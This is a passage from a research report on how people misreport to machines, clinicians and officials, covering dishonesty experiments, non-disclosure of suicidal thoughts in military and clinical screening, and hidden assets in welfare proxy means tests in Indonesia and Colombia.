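A group that reports 62% wins has therefore lied about roughly 24% of its losing tosses. The percentage shows how much a group lied but not who lied. The table gives the results for the four ways of reporting, with two figures for any condition the researchers ran twice, a year apart.

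| Who or what received the report | Reported wins | Losing tosses reported as wins |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by voice call | 53.5%, 54.0% | 7.6% |
| A person, by text chat | 55.9% | 11.8% |
| An automated voice system | 60.1% | 20.2% |
| An online form | 62.0%, 61.3% | 23.4% |

People lied about three times as often on the form as in a call with a person. The automated system played recordings of the experimenters' voices, but people weren't significantly more honest with it than with the form. Neither the form nor the automated system used AI. Honesty also didn't differ significantly between people who spoke to a human and people who typed to one.

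The experimenters knew everyone's name in all four conditions, so anonymity can't explain the gap. Fear of getting caught is an unlikely explanation too, because cautious people lied about as much as risk-takers. Maréchal and colleagues think people wanted to avoid looking dishonest to another person. If everyone were honest, about 5.5% of participants would report eight or more wins. Results that high made up 8.4% of reports to people and 20.9% of reports to machines. Reports of six or seven wins, which are easier to believe, were about equally common whether people reported to a person or a machine.

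In a further experiment, 380 new participants reported ten tosses on a form and then chose whether to report another ten by form or by calling the experimenter. About half chose each. For each extra win people had claimed the first time, they were almost 4 percentage points more likely to choose the form. When people can choose how to report, those who lie may be more likely to choose a form.

*Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Djawadi, 2025) reports that Biener and Waeber (2024) also found that people were more honest with a human than with a chatbot about the result of a private, paid draw. Unlike the Zurich experiment, Biener and Waeber's found that people were as honest on an ordinary online form as in a chat with a person. A conversational machine may therefore affect people differently from a form.

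The broader research also suggests that people feel less moral restraint towards machines. Zhou (2025) reviewed 162 studies that compared how people treat artificial agents and other people in matched situations. People were less helpful to the agents and less morally engaged with them, and attributed less responsibility to them.

### When the machine can check the answer

Many real assessors can check at least some answers and penalise false ones. Protte and Djawadi built this into an experiment with 170 students in Germany. Each student privately drew a card numbered from 1 to 6 from an urn and reported the number. One student per session, roughly one in 17, then won €15 times the reported number. The researchers had filled the urn almost entirely with 2s, so they could tell that nearly anyone reporting a higher number was lying.

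The winner's report then had a 10% chance of being checked if it was 1, 20% if it was 2, and so on up to 60% if it was 6. If the check revealed a lie, a second draw decided whether to penalise it, and bigger lies were more likely to lead to a penalty. A penalised winner received only €7.50 times the true number.

A winner who drew a 2 and reported it honestly received €30. If the same winner reported 4, the chance of a penalty was 20% (a 40% chance of a check, then a 50% chance of a penalty). That left an 80% chance of €60 and a 20% chance of €15, for an expected prize of €51. Reporting 6 doubled the chance of a penalty to 40% but raised the expected prize to €60. Anyone who cared only about the average payout would report 6, while a more cautious person might report 4.

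The researchers told some students that a person would carry out these steps and others that an algorithm would. In each group, some students knew the rules, and others knew only that the person or algorithm would decide whether to check the card and reduce the prize. The real odds were the same for everyone. The algorithm followed fixed rules, and the researchers did not describe it as AI.

| Behaviour | Human, rules disclosed | Algorithm, rules disclosed | Human, rules undisclosed | Algorithm, rules undisclosed |
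|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 48 | 41 | 43 | 38 |
| Honest | 52.1% | 51.2% | 60.5% | 42.1% |
| Lied, but reported less than 6 | 35.4% | 39.0% | 18.6% | 10.5% |
| Reported 6 | 12.5% | 9.7% | 20.9% | 47.4% |

When students knew the rules, whether a person or an algorithm checked them made almost no difference. Among those who didn't, 47.4% of students facing the algorithm told the biggest possible lie, compared with 20.9% of those facing a person. The share who lied at all ranged from 39.5% to 57.9%, but these differences were not significant, so the clearest effect was on the size of the lies.

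This pattern arises partly because students who knew the rules also knew that bigger lies were riskier, which gave them a reason to lie only a little. Without that information, a student who had decided to lie had less reason to stop at 4. Small lies became less common with the human checker too, but many more students went all the way to 6 with the algorithm.

Protte and Djawadi suggest that lying to a machine whose rules haven't been explained feels like gambling, while lying to a person feels wrong. The difference disappeared when students knew the rules, which may be because a person who must follow a published procedure has no room for judgement. Fear of detection doesn't explain the result well, because students in all groups generally thought that humans made more mistakes and used more discretion than machines, which should have made a human seem easier to fool.

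When the rules were undisclosed, students who lied told lies that were on average 0.75 standard deviations larger to the algorithm than to the person, but the groups were small, with 22 and 17 liars (p = 0.044). Protte and Djawadi advise caution about results this close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Hiding the algorithm's rules had twice as large an effect, at 1.5 standard deviations, and the evidence for it is stronger.

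The money at stake was also small. About one student in 17 won, so changing a 2 to a 6 raised a student's expected earnings by less than €2. Even a penalised winner went home with money, whereas a claimant or patient who gives the wrong answer may end up worse off than before.

### Shame and consequences

People may withhold the truth out of shame, because they are uncomfortable with how another person will judge their answer, or because they want to avoid what someone might later do with it, such as calling the patient in or stopping a payment. These two reasons are easy to confuse. A machine can reduce shame because nobody is listening, but an official can act on a chatbot's record just as on a nurse's notes.

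Shame can also encourage honesty or discourage it. A soldier who is ashamed of an illness may admit more when no person is listening. But a participant in Zurich may be ashamed to give a false answer because it looks like cheating, and so may lie more without a human listener. The same machine could therefore make people more truthful about depression and less truthful about their income. Within one welfare form, it could make it easier both to admit to having no toilet and to conceal a car.

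Shame has to matter a lot in someone's decision before a machine changes it, as the earlier example of the new mother with symptoms of depression shows. She felt only slight embarrassment, and telling someone about her symptoms stopped being worthwhile once she put the chance of a child protection inquiry at just under 6%. If a chatbot removed all her embarrassment, this limit would rise only to just under 7%.

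A mother with 30 points of embarrassment would never tell a person, because her embarrassment outweighs the expected benefit of 20 points. If a chatbot removed that embarrassment and she put the chance of an inquiry at 5%, she would disclose, because her expected loss would be only 15 points. But she would keep quiet if she doubted that the chatbot would help. If she thought it had only a 35% chance of getting her treatment that she values at 40 points, her expected benefit would be 14 points, less than her expected loss. The short reports in the Würzburg experiment may partly reflect this kind of doubt.

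A machine could also make people more afraid of the consequences of what they say. A patient may expect a nurse to let an ambiguous remark pass but expect software to record and flag it. The German students' belief that humans use more discretion fits this idea, but their experiment did not test it with patients. People may also adjust their answers to what they think a machine values, as Goergen and colleagues found with selection assessments. They could do this without feeling shame or fear.

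*Disclosure is not destigmatization* argues that a person who confides in a chatbot may go on hiding the same symptoms from clinicians, family and employers. It calls this stigma buffering, because the chatbot shields the person from other people's judgement without changing what those people think. The protection may not last if the chatbot passes its record to a clinician, as Limbic Access does. A patient who knows this may feel almost as exposed as in a face-to-face interview.

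Lucas and colleagues' second study is weak evidence that people can remain afraid to report symptoms even when they answer anonymously to a machine. Serving members reported an average of 0.16 symptoms across the two versions, compared with 1.27 for veterans, and the virtual interviewer did not significantly narrow the gap. Serving members still had military careers to protect, but they may also have had fewer symptoms, and the sample appears to have included few serving members.

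Separating the two causes requires varying both the assessor and the consequences, and few experiments do. Protte and Djawadi point out that most research on lying involves no possible penalty. Their experiment includes a penalty, but it is the same in every group, and only the checker and the students' knowledge of the rules change.

A suitable experiment for military screening would randomly assign soldiers to a human or a virtual interviewer, and tell half of each group that their answers would go into their health records. If shame were the main obstacle, soldiers would tell the virtual interviewer more, whether or not their answers went on record. If they mainly feared for their careers, they would tell either interviewer less when their answers went on record. Lucas and colleagues tested only one of these four conditions, the virtual interviewer with anonymous answers.

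## Do people hide symptoms when a mental health screening has consequences?

When the US Army asked soldiers in one brigade about suicidal thoughts, 1.2% reported them on an official form and 4.7% on an anonymous form with the same question. Comparisons like this are good evidence that people hide symptoms from screenings that can affect their lives. But an anonymous form removes two reasons to hide symptoms, because nobody can act on the answers and nobody can think less of the person who gave them. British troops who put their names on a form with no consequences still reported less post-traumatic stress than those who stayed anonymous.

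Most of these studies relied on clinicians, researchers or simple rules to assess people. There is little direct evidence on automated systems, and most of it is about people's opinions of these systems rather than what people disclose to them.

### One brigade, two forms

In the 30 days before they return home, American troops complete the Post-Deployment Health Assessment, the official form in Lucas and colleagues' study. A clinician then examines each soldier and can refer them for treatment. The process doesn't use AI.

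Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* describes a study, published in 2011, in which Colonel Christopher Warner and colleagues tested this form. About 3,500 soldiers completed the official form on a computer, according to Fox News' *Mental health tests don't catch all troubled troops*. As the brigade prepared to leave Iraq, the researchers invited 2,500 of its members to answer the same mental health questions anonymously on paper, and 1,712 did.

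| Problem reported | Official form | Anonymous form | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% | 2.9 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.9 |
| Worry about conflict with a spouse or family | 5.4% | 8.6% | 1.6 |

Warner and colleagues found that reports of depression, PTSD, suicidal thoughts and interest in getting help were two to four times as common on the anonymous form. The gap was smaller for family conflict, which probably seems less of a threat to a military career.

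The anonymous form was voluntary, so soldiers with problems may have been more likely to fill it in, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. The anonymous forms identified about 207 soldiers with depression or PTSD (12.1% of 1,712), while the official forms identified about 147 among all 3,500. Even if every soldier who skipped the anonymous form was well, the official form missed about 60 people. For suicidal thoughts, the figures are about 80 and 42. This assumes that the anonymous answers were accurate, but soldiers had little reason to exaggerate on a form nobody could trace to them.

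Of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD, 20.3% said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form. The rate of positive screens was about two-thirds lower on that form than when soldiers answered anonymously, a larger gap than the reported discomfort would suggest. Some soldiers may have hidden symptoms without feeling uncomfortable about it, and the change from computer to paper may have had some effect.

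Soldiers worried about their careers and about how superiors and comrades would treat them. Many also believed that a positive result would delay their return home, although Elspeth Cameron Ritchie, a former Army psychiatrist, told Psychiatric News that this was never official policy. The Army screens soldiers again three to six months after their return, partly to find conditions they didn't reveal the first time. According to another Psychiatric News report, the share of troops back from Iraq who were at risk rose between the two screenings, from 17% to 27% among active-duty troops and from 17.5% to 35.5% among National Guard members and reservists. Some troops may have hidden their symptoms until they were home, but others may have become ill later.

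### Names without consequences

*Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?* (Fear, Seddon and colleagues, 2012) came closer to isolating the effect of anonymity. In early 2009 the researchers handed paper questionnaires to British military personnel in Iraq, and 611 people completed one. Every second questionnaire asked for the person's name, service number and home address. The researchers told both groups that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care. People who believed this had little to fear from giving their names, except that a researcher might identify them.

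On the anonymous form, 4.8% of respondents had probable PTSD, compared with 1.7% on the named form. Milder symptoms were also more common on the anonymous form, at 5.8% compared with 2.4%. Rates of common mental disorders such as depression and anxiety were 22.9% on the anonymous form and 18.1% on the named form, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The gap for common mental disorders was larger than the gap for PTSD (4.8 percentage points against 3.1), but the study was too small to tell whether that larger gap was real. The PTSD result rests on 15 people in one group and 5 in the other. The study therefore doesn't show that anonymity affects reports of PTSD but not of depression. Fear and colleagues found the contrast puzzling, and suggested that personnel may see a traumatic stress disorder as a greater sign of weakness.

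The questionnaire also asked what might stop people from seeking help. People were more likely to agree on the anonymous form than on the named form that others would see them as weak (46.6% against 34.2%) and that seeking help would be too embarrassing (41.6% against 32.5%). About 41% of each group thought that seeking help would affect their career. People who gave their names were therefore less willing to admit to embarrassment, but just as willing to mention career worries. The researchers tested eleven such statements without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of these differences could be due to chance.

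*Under Reporting of Suicide Ideation in US Army Population Screening* (2017) compared soldiers' answers in an official health reassessment with their answers to two research questionnaires, one anonymous and one linked to the reassessment. Soldiers reported suicidal thoughts in 5.1% of the anonymous questionnaires, 3.0% of the linked ones and 0.9% of the official reassessments. Half of the drop came with the loss of anonymity and half with the move from a research questionnaire to the Army's own assessment.

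That even split shouldn't be taken to show how much was shame and how much was fear, because a soldier might have worried that the Army would see the linked questionnaire. SPRC's *Underreporting of Suicidal Ideation among U.S. Army Personnel* adds that the official questions were asked in a spoken interview, with different timing and wording from the questionnaires. Of the soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts anonymously, 56.4% had told nobody. Career worries alone don't explain why someone would also keep quiet with friends and family.

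*Deployment-related depression screening, 2001-2008* (Welsh, Federinko and colleagues, 2014) compared service members' official answers about depression with the answers the same people gave in a long-running research survey within 30 days, a comparison that anonymous forms don't allow. Kappa, a measure of agreement, is 0 when answers match no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always match. It was 0.56 for Reserve and National Guard members and 0.41 for active-duty members. Active-duty members were also more likely to report symptoms to the researchers but not to the military. This fits a fear of career damage, since active-duty members depend on the military for their full-time job, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

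### Answers checked against medical records

All these studies compare one self-report with another. *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* (Nevin, 2009) instead compares self-reports with recorded diagnoses. Before deployment, American troops fill in a form that asks whether they have sought counselling or care for their mental health in the past year. Nevin started with 15,195 American service members who had deployed to Afghanistan by early 2007, and found forms for 11,179 of them. Of these, 465 had received a mental health diagnosis in the year before they left, but only 224 of the 465 (48.2%) answered yes.

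Not all of the other 241 gave a false answer. The diagnoses included attention-deficit disorders and short-term reactions to stress, and a doctor can record either during a visit that the patient doesn't think of as mental health care. The question was much clearer for people who had been hospitalized mainly for a mental disorder, and six of the seven with forms on file answered yes.

Nevin's method may also have made service members look less honest than they were. He studied only people who had deployed, so the data left out anyone who admitted to treatment and was kept home as a result. This probably had a small effect, because the form rarely led to action. Health workers made relevant referrals for 31 of the 11,179 people, and another 210 people in the wider group deployed even though their forms said "not deployable". If service members hid treatment because they feared being kept home,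 they feared something that seldom happened.

### Patients and their clinicians

Patients outside the military also hide symptoms from clinicians, including clinicians they have chosen to see. In *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats*, Levy and colleagues surveyed 4,510 American adults in two online samples, the second limited to people aged 50 and over. They asked whether participants had ever avoided telling a clinician about abuse, sexual assault, depression or suicidal thoughts. In each sample, about 42% of those who had been abused and about 37% of those who had had suicidal thoughts said they had done so. For depression, the figures were 38.1% in the first sample and 29.0% in the second. For sexual assault, they were 28.8% and 41.6%.

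The question covered respondents' whole lives, so some may have told another clinician later. In the older sample, people in worse health were more likely to have withheld something. Warner and colleagues found a similar pattern in the Army, where soldiers who screened positive were less willing to report their symptoms officially.

*Non-disclosing youth* (McGillivray, Rheinberger and colleagues, 2022) found, by contrast, that the people at highest risk in its sample were the most likely to disclose suicidal thoughts. It studied 513 Australians aged 16 to 25 who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year and had seen a mental health professional during that time. Of these, 39% had not told the professional about the thoughts. Those who did not disclose had milder thoughts on average, and 28% of them had attempted suicide at some point, compared with 59% of those who disclosed.

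Of the 191 who had said nothing, 133 worried that the professional would not keep the information confidential. Many other reasons were unrelated to consequences. Eighty-one said that the thoughts interfered with their lives less than other problems did, and 61 said that the professional had never asked. A clinic that assumed all 191 were deliberately hiding their thoughts would overestimate how many people do so.

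The same person may also give different answers at different visits. An American children's hospital screens every patient aged 10 or over with four questions about suicide, including whether they have ever tried to kill themselves. If a patient answers yes to any of them, a member of staff should assess them further. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* (Ros, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 later screenings of patients who had once reported an attempt. In 140 of these, the patient said they had never tried to kill themselves.

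In 26 cases the first answer had been wrong, often because the patient had made plans but not an attempt. In another 40, staff assessed the patient anyway, usually because they knew the patient's history or saw other signs of risk. In the remaining 74, staff did not assess the patient at the later visit.

Ros and colleagues had only medical records, so they could not ask patients why they had changed their answers. Of the 74 later visits, 93% were for a physical complaint, so some patients may have thought the question irrelevant or wanted to avoid a long conversation about something else. They had not necessarily had a bad experience of intervention either, because 35 of the 74 had received no risk assessment after their first disclosure.

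People may also deny past symptoms because they have forgotten them. *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss* compared suicidal thoughts that adolescents recorded at the time with their later accounts. The adolescents were more likely to deny thoughts that had been mild or infrequent, which are easier to forget. A suicide attempt is much harder to forget than a passing thought, so forgetting explains less of what Ros and colleagues found.

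### Embarrassment and fear of intervention

Interviews can show motives that medical records leave out. In *I just held it to myself*, Kobylski, Schroeder and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people, 12 of them in the United States, who had experienced suicidal thoughts during pregnancy or in the year after giving birth. Several feared involuntary hospitalisation. One told her therapist that she had suicidal thoughts but not how serious they were, because "you don't want to tell them so much that they hospitalize you". Another played down her thoughts because she expected staff to send her to hospital before trying therapy or medication.

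People who fear the consequences of a screening can answer some questions truthfully and others falsely. One mother reported all her other symptoms of depression but answered no to the question about harming herself. She wanted help, but believed the question was meant to identify mothers whose children should be taken away. Her total score would still have shown that she was depressed, but the answer most likely to trigger urgent action was false.

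Other participants doubted that the person asking could help them, so even a small risk or a little embarrassment could keep them quiet. A few did not think of their thoughts as "suicidal" and would have answered no without meaning to hide anything.

Embarrassment and fear of intervention often occur together. In Levy and colleagues' two samples, 62% and 51% of the people who withheld information said they wanted to avoid difficult follow-up, and 57% and 53% said they didn't want the information in a medical record. Over 70% gave embarrassment as a reason, so many people must have had both kinds of reason. Levy and colleagues treat the concern about records as a form of stigma, but a patient might equally fear that an insurer or employer will see the record. The young Australians' concern about confidentiality is similarly ambiguous.

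*Characterizing Silence* separated the two motives statistically. It asked adolescents why they had not disclosed suicidal thoughts or behaviour to the family member or friend they usually confided in, then grouped the reasons that tended to occur together. Fear of a negative reaction and resistance to intervention formed separate groups, as did playing down the problem and wanting to handle it alone. The adolescents were deciding whether to tell someone close to them rather than a clinician, so the mix of motives may differ in a clinic.

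The military studies suggest that both embarrassment and concern about consequences lead people to hide symptoms. Fear and colleagues removed the prospect of intervention and still found less reported PTSD on named forms, which suggests embarrassment or a general reluctance to be identified. The extra drop in the Army's official reassessments suggests that consequences also matter, although the differences in wording and format weaken that conclusion. None of these studies varied embarrassment and consequences independently.

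### What happens when people disclose

In several of these studies, most people did tell someone. About 61% of the young Australians had told their mental health professional about their suicidal thoughts, and patients at the children's hospital confirmed their earlier attempt in about 71% of later screenings. More than half of the people with serious problems in Levy and colleagues' samples said they had never avoided telling a clinician about them.

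Disclosure often helps, too. Among the young Australians, 52 said they had told their professional because an earlier conversation about suicidal thoughts had been helpful, while 25 had kept quiet because an earlier response had upset them. In Kobylski and colleagues' study, one mother's obstetrician saw her during a lunch break and prescribed medication. The mother remained depressed but said she was no longer suicidal. Others told a professional and got little help. One doctor ended the conversation after learning that the patient already had a psychiatrist.

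Screening can also help overall, even when some people hide their symptoms. Medical Xpress' *Predeployment mental health screening of soldiers reduces combat stress* (2011) describes another study by Warner and colleagues, of more than 20,000 soldiers, which compared three brigades that had gone through a more systematic screening before deployment with three that had not. The screened brigades had 78% fewer psychiatric or behavioural problems in Iraq and half as many suicidal thoughts and behaviours. The brigades may have differed in other ways, but the screening could hardly have produced this result if everyone had evaded it. According to *Mental Health Standards for Combat Deployment*, the stricter screening did not disqualify large numbers of soldiers.

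Someone who gives a false answer on a form may still look for help elsewhere. Fear and colleagues cite research that found screening had missed many of the returning American troops who attended mental health clinics. These troops may have wanted treatment but preferred to arrange it themselves.

Good outcomes among people who disclosed do not prove that others were wrong to keep quiet. People are more likely to disclose when they trust the clinician, and the young Australians who disclosed reported better relationships with theirs. A patient with a less sympathetic clinician might have had a worse experience. Still, the evidence suggests that many people overestimate the risk of drastic intervention, as Knorr and Ammerman's participants appear to have done.

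### Automated systems

In Knorr and Ammerman's phone surveys, many participants hid or under-rated suicidal thoughts. This is the closest direct evidence on how people respond to an automatic trigger, though the trigger was a simple rule rather than AI. Knorr and Ammerman also cite an earlier study in which participants kept completing surveys after researchers had contacted them about a high score, but commonly under-reported suicidal intent so that they would stay below the threshold. The under-reporting would not have shown up in the study's completion figures.

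The researchers' follow-up calls may have helped some people. When participants had reported stronger suicidal thoughts than usual, their next ratings rose 0.39 standard deviations less if a researcher had checked on them in between. But a participant who had just received a call had a reason to give a lower rating, to avoid another call. The surveys can't separate real improvement from hidden symptoms, although many participants later said that the calls had helped more, and for longer, than the ratings suggest.

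#### Models that read health records

Some health systems use machine-learning models, like the one Boudreaux and colleagues describe, to estimate suicide risk from existing records instead of relying on patients' answers. Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues (2022), in *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm*, interviewed 62 patients from three American health systems. Two were testing such a model and the third was considering one.

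The model flagged the 5% of patients at highest risk in one trial and the top 2.5% in the other. A clinician or case manager then asked each flagged patient about suicide. At one clinic, the flag was meant to prompt these questions even if the patient had denied suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire, so a false denial would not necessarily prevent a follow-up.

Staff did not tell patients about the model, and those interviewed usually didn't know that it had flagged them, so they could not have changed their answers because of it. The interviews show how patients felt about the idea once researchers had explained it. Of the 62 patients interviewed, 42 reacted positively, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were opposed. Thirteen feared that a flag could lead to coercive or inappropriate treatment or legal trouble, and some of them had experienced involuntary hospitalisation or a police visit. One patient's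 first thought was "what are you going to do to me?" Another said that people might hide risk factors from their doctors for fear of hospitalisation, which would leave gaps in the records the model uses.

*Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers* (2025) tested a similar model on a much larger scale, using more than a million annual health assessments from 452,473 soldiers. In the six months after an assessment, 95% of suicide attempts were by soldiers who had denied being suicidal. Some had probably hidden their thoughts, but others may have answered truthfully and become suicidal later.

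A model that used a wide range of administrative data did much better. About 79% of the time, it gave a higher risk score to a soldier who went on to attempt suicide than to one who did not. The quarter of soldiers with the highest scores accounted for 69.5% of attempts.

Administrative data are harder to falsify than an answer on a form, but people can still influence what goes into them. A soldier who knows that a diagnosis raises his score could avoid the clinic or pay for treatment elsewhere. Neither study measured whether anyone did this. If staff keep the model secret, patients have no reason to do this at first, but they may trust the clinic less if they find out later.

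#### Chatbots, text messages and school software

Mental health chatbots ask patients directly, so false answers are easier to give. Ghosh, Tack and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, asked 30 Americans aged 18 to 24 with recent suicidal thoughts about a hypothetical automated text service that would help them write a safety plan, which lists ways of coping and people to contact in a crisis. Participants had already said they feared that professionals would report them or send them to hospital. A student who had begun seeing a university counsellor was reluctant to be honest because "I don't know what she'll do if I tell her".

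Participants said they might share more with a non-judgemental program than with a helpline worker, but only if the program kept them anonymous. One pointed out that a text service would always have the user's phone number. Others worried that someone else might pick up their phone and read the messages. The participants were predicting how they would respond to a service that did not exist, in discussions held in late 2022 and early 2023, when few people had much experience with AI chatbots.

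The older screenings suggest how patients might respond to a triage chatbot such as Limbic Access, which can alert a clinic. These patients asked for therapy, so most have good reason to report low mood or anxiety. Some may still deny suicidal thoughts, like the mother who reported every other symptom, if they expect an alert to lead to a hospital stay. Others may leave out information without meaning to hide it, by giving short or vague descriptions like those in the Würzburg experiment. Either effect could differ greatly in size from the military figures, because a patient who wants therapy has more to gain from honesty than a soldier waiting to go home.

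Software that scans pupils' messages at school works differently, because it reads what they write to other people or type for their own purposes. Pupils have no reason to hide anything from the scanning unless they know about it, in which case they can avoid certain subjects or move the conversation to a personal phone. The young Australians' concern about confidentiality suggests that alerts to parents or teachers would lead some pupils to do this, but it gives little indication of how many.

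General-purpose chatbots whose makers may alert others raise the same problem in a more private setting. People may tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. In the 2017 study, more than half of the soldiers with suicidal thoughts had told nobody. An alert could bring help to someone in danger, but it could also lead other users to stop mentioning suicide or switch to another chatbot. A company that counted only its alerts would miss the people who had stopped talking about suicide. To estimate both effects, it would need to compare what people disclose before and after they learn about the alerts, or randomly vary how clearly it explains them. It would also need to find out whether those who kept quiet got help elsewhere.

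## Do people conceal or misreport information in welfare assessments?

People who apply for welfare usually want to qualify, so they may hide a television or a motorcycle. Parents facing a child protection agency, like the soldiers and new mothers who hid symptoms, may instead conceal that they need help, for example that they are short of food or money.

Households conceal possessions, though in Colombia local officials appear to have invented many of the false answers. American mothers have hidden hardship from services that might report them to child protection. In California, enrolment in public health insurance fell faster among undocumented adults than among other adults after federal agencies began sharing records with immigration enforcement, but several other things changed in the same months. Most of this behaviour was a response to officials, fixed formulas or shared records. Some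 child protection agencies use predictive models, but the only evidence on how families respond to the models is opinion.

### How a proxy means test works

Where most people work informally, a government has no tax records of their income. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, describe the usual substitute, a proxy means test. Census takers go door to door and record things such as roofing material, family size and whether the household owns a refrigerator. A formula then predicts the household's income or spending from these answers, and households below a cut-off qualify for benefits. Officials usually derive the formula from survey data on what households own and spend. The scoring is automated but doesn't use AI. Pakistan, Nigeria, Mexico, Indonesia and the Philippines all use such tests.

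Suppose a formula predicts monthly spending per person by starting at $60, adding $15 for a tiled floor, $12 for a refrigerator and $20 for a flat-screen television, and subtracting $6 for each child. A family with all three items and two children gets a prediction of $95. If the cut-off is $90, the family doesn't qualify. If it hides the television, the prediction falls to $75 and the family qualifies.

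A test like this acts as a tax on whatever it counts. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that Indonesia's test would amount to a 15% tax on spending for households that fully understood it. People could respond by lying about their possessions or by going without them. In the 18th and 19th centuries, people in England and Scotland boarded up their windows to avoid a tax on them. Governments almost always keep the formula secret to prevent such responses, although anyone can see which questions the census takers ask.

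### Missing televisions in Indonesia

Indonesia runs a census of poorer households about every three years. Between June and August 2015, it covered 25 million households, about 40% of the population, across all 34 provinces. Banerjee and colleagues worked with the government to add two questions, and randomly assigned each province one of two versions of each. One question asked about either flat-screen televisions or the number of rooms, and the other asked about either active phone SIM cards or a modern toilet. J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Program Targeting Strategies* reports that 16 provinces got the television question and 18 got the SIM card question.

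Households had good reason to think their answers mattered. Officials had held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the census would help decide who received benefits. The government also tended to reuse its questions, so a family asked about televisions in 2015 could expect the same question next time. Only a few officials knew that the formula ignored the new questions.

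The researchers compared provinces using a separate national survey of about 300,000 households, because the census hadn't asked about televisions in the other provinces. The survey asked every household about all four items and played no part in allocating benefits. The table shows how reported ownership differed in provinces where the census had asked about each item.

| Item in the census | Average in the survey, 2016 | Difference in March 2016 | Difference in March 2017 |
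|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-screen television | 11.0% of households | −1.7 percentage points | −0.4 percentage points |
| SIM cards | 2.18 per household | +0.004 cards | −0.03 people with a phone (the survey had changed its question) |
| Rooms | 6.15 per household | −0.14 rooms | −0.18 rooms |
| Modern toilet | 67.2% of households | +0.5 percentage points | +1.2 percentage points |

The only statistically significant result was a 15% fall in reported televisions in 2016, about six months after the census. Without adjustments for earlier differences between districts, the fall is still significant on its own, but not after a correction for testing four items.

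Reported ownership could have fallen because families stopped buying televisions or because they owned them and said they didn't. To find out which, the researchers obtained monthly sales figures from a market research firm whose data covered 85 to 90% of the market. Sales over a few months are small compared with the number of televisions already in homes, so sales would have had to drop by 61% to reduce ownership by 15%. They didn't drop, and the researchers could rule out a fall of more than about 4%. They concluded that false answers accounted for at least 96% of the decline in reported ownership. The sales figures don't capture families selling or giving away old sets, but many of those sets would have ended up in other homes.

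Phone companies' records showed no significant change in the number of active SIM cards either, though these estimates were much less precise.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest why people hid televisions and not the other items. They rebuilt the government's formula to include the four new questions, and found that denying a television would have raised many owners' chance of qualifying by 12 percentage points. Lying about any of the other items would have added 3.5 to 7 points. Families didn't know these figures, but they could guess that a flat-screen television marked them as better off, since only one household in nine reported owning one. A television is also easier to hide than a room or a toilet. Indonesians often tell of neighbours who cover theirs with a tarpaulin when census takers arrive.

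By March 2017 the gap in reported televisions had almost disappeared. The experiment doesn't show why. People may have forgotten the question, or they may have worried less once the government started using its new list of beneficiaries early that year.

The researchers judged that proxy means tests barely distort what people buy. They think complexity may be part of the reason. Indonesia's test uses 34 housing characteristics and assets, so a family can't easily work out what it would gain by giving one up. Simpler rules may distort purchases more. The charity GiveDirectly at first chose households partly by whether they had a thatched roof, which gave families near the margin a reason to put off buying a metal one.

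This reassurance applies to purchases, not to data. Governments use the national survey to calculate poverty rates, and in 2016 it recorded a difference in television ownership that didn't exist. Only about 40% of households had received the census, so if nobody else changed their answers, reported ownership among those households must have fallen by about 4 percentage points. But others may have heard about the question from neighbours. *Poor Mothers and Habits of Hiding* describes similar caution among poor American families, who are wary of researchers as well as the authorities.

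### Who changed the answers in Colombia?

Colombia's Census of the Poor gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its utilities, housing, education and demographics (including income). In towns and cities, a score of 47 or less qualified people for subsidised health insurance. Municipalities interviewed families and entered the answers into a computer program, which applied a fixed formula and used no AI.

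Sometime after July 1997, the central government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, found that a sharp break then appeared in the scores, with many more people just below the cut-off than just above it. Their 2010 draft, which covers about 18 million people, shows the break growing from 1998 to 2003. They found no such break in scores they calculated from ordinary household surveys, which had no effect on benefits.

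They also looked for families in the same municipality and month whose answers were almost identical. They found about 415,000 people in such families, roughly 2% of the total. Of these people, 97% scored below 47, compared with about half the people in a 1993 national survey. 91% were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day, and all of them scored 31. They lived in different neighbourhoods, but their records showed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person.

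Tens of thousands of households are unlikely to have coordinated this themselves. The recorded scores usually matched the recorded answers, so whoever was responsible had mostly changed the answers and let the program calculate the scores. Mayors' administrations ran the census, and the break at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more closely contested. Camacho and Conover conclude that local politicians used the scores to win votes. Some had exploited the system even before they knew the formula, by holding more interviews around election time, when many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify.

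Some households probably cheated too. Camacho and Conover mention stories of people hiding possessions and borrowing one another's children, but their method is poorly suited to detecting this. A family that doesn't know the formula can't aim for a score of 47, so its false answers would lower its score without adding to a cluster just below the cut-off. Martinelli and Parker's study of home visits in Mexico is much better evidence of what applicants themselves do.

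Colombia's experience therefore doesn't show how the public would behave if it knew a formula, because the people who learned it were officials, who could change the data without any household's help. An analyst who took the Colombian records at face value could blame poor families for lies that officials had told on their behalf. Indonesian families saw the questions but never learned the weights. An experiment in Kenya with a formula based on phone use comes closer to testing what people do when they know the weights.

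### Hiding hardship from child protection

Hardship that helps a family qualify for benefits can count against a parent when a child protection agency assesses the risk to a child. Fong (2019), in *Concealment and Constraint*, studied poor mothers who hid hardship from services because they feared child protection and the people who might report them to it; no algorithm was involved.

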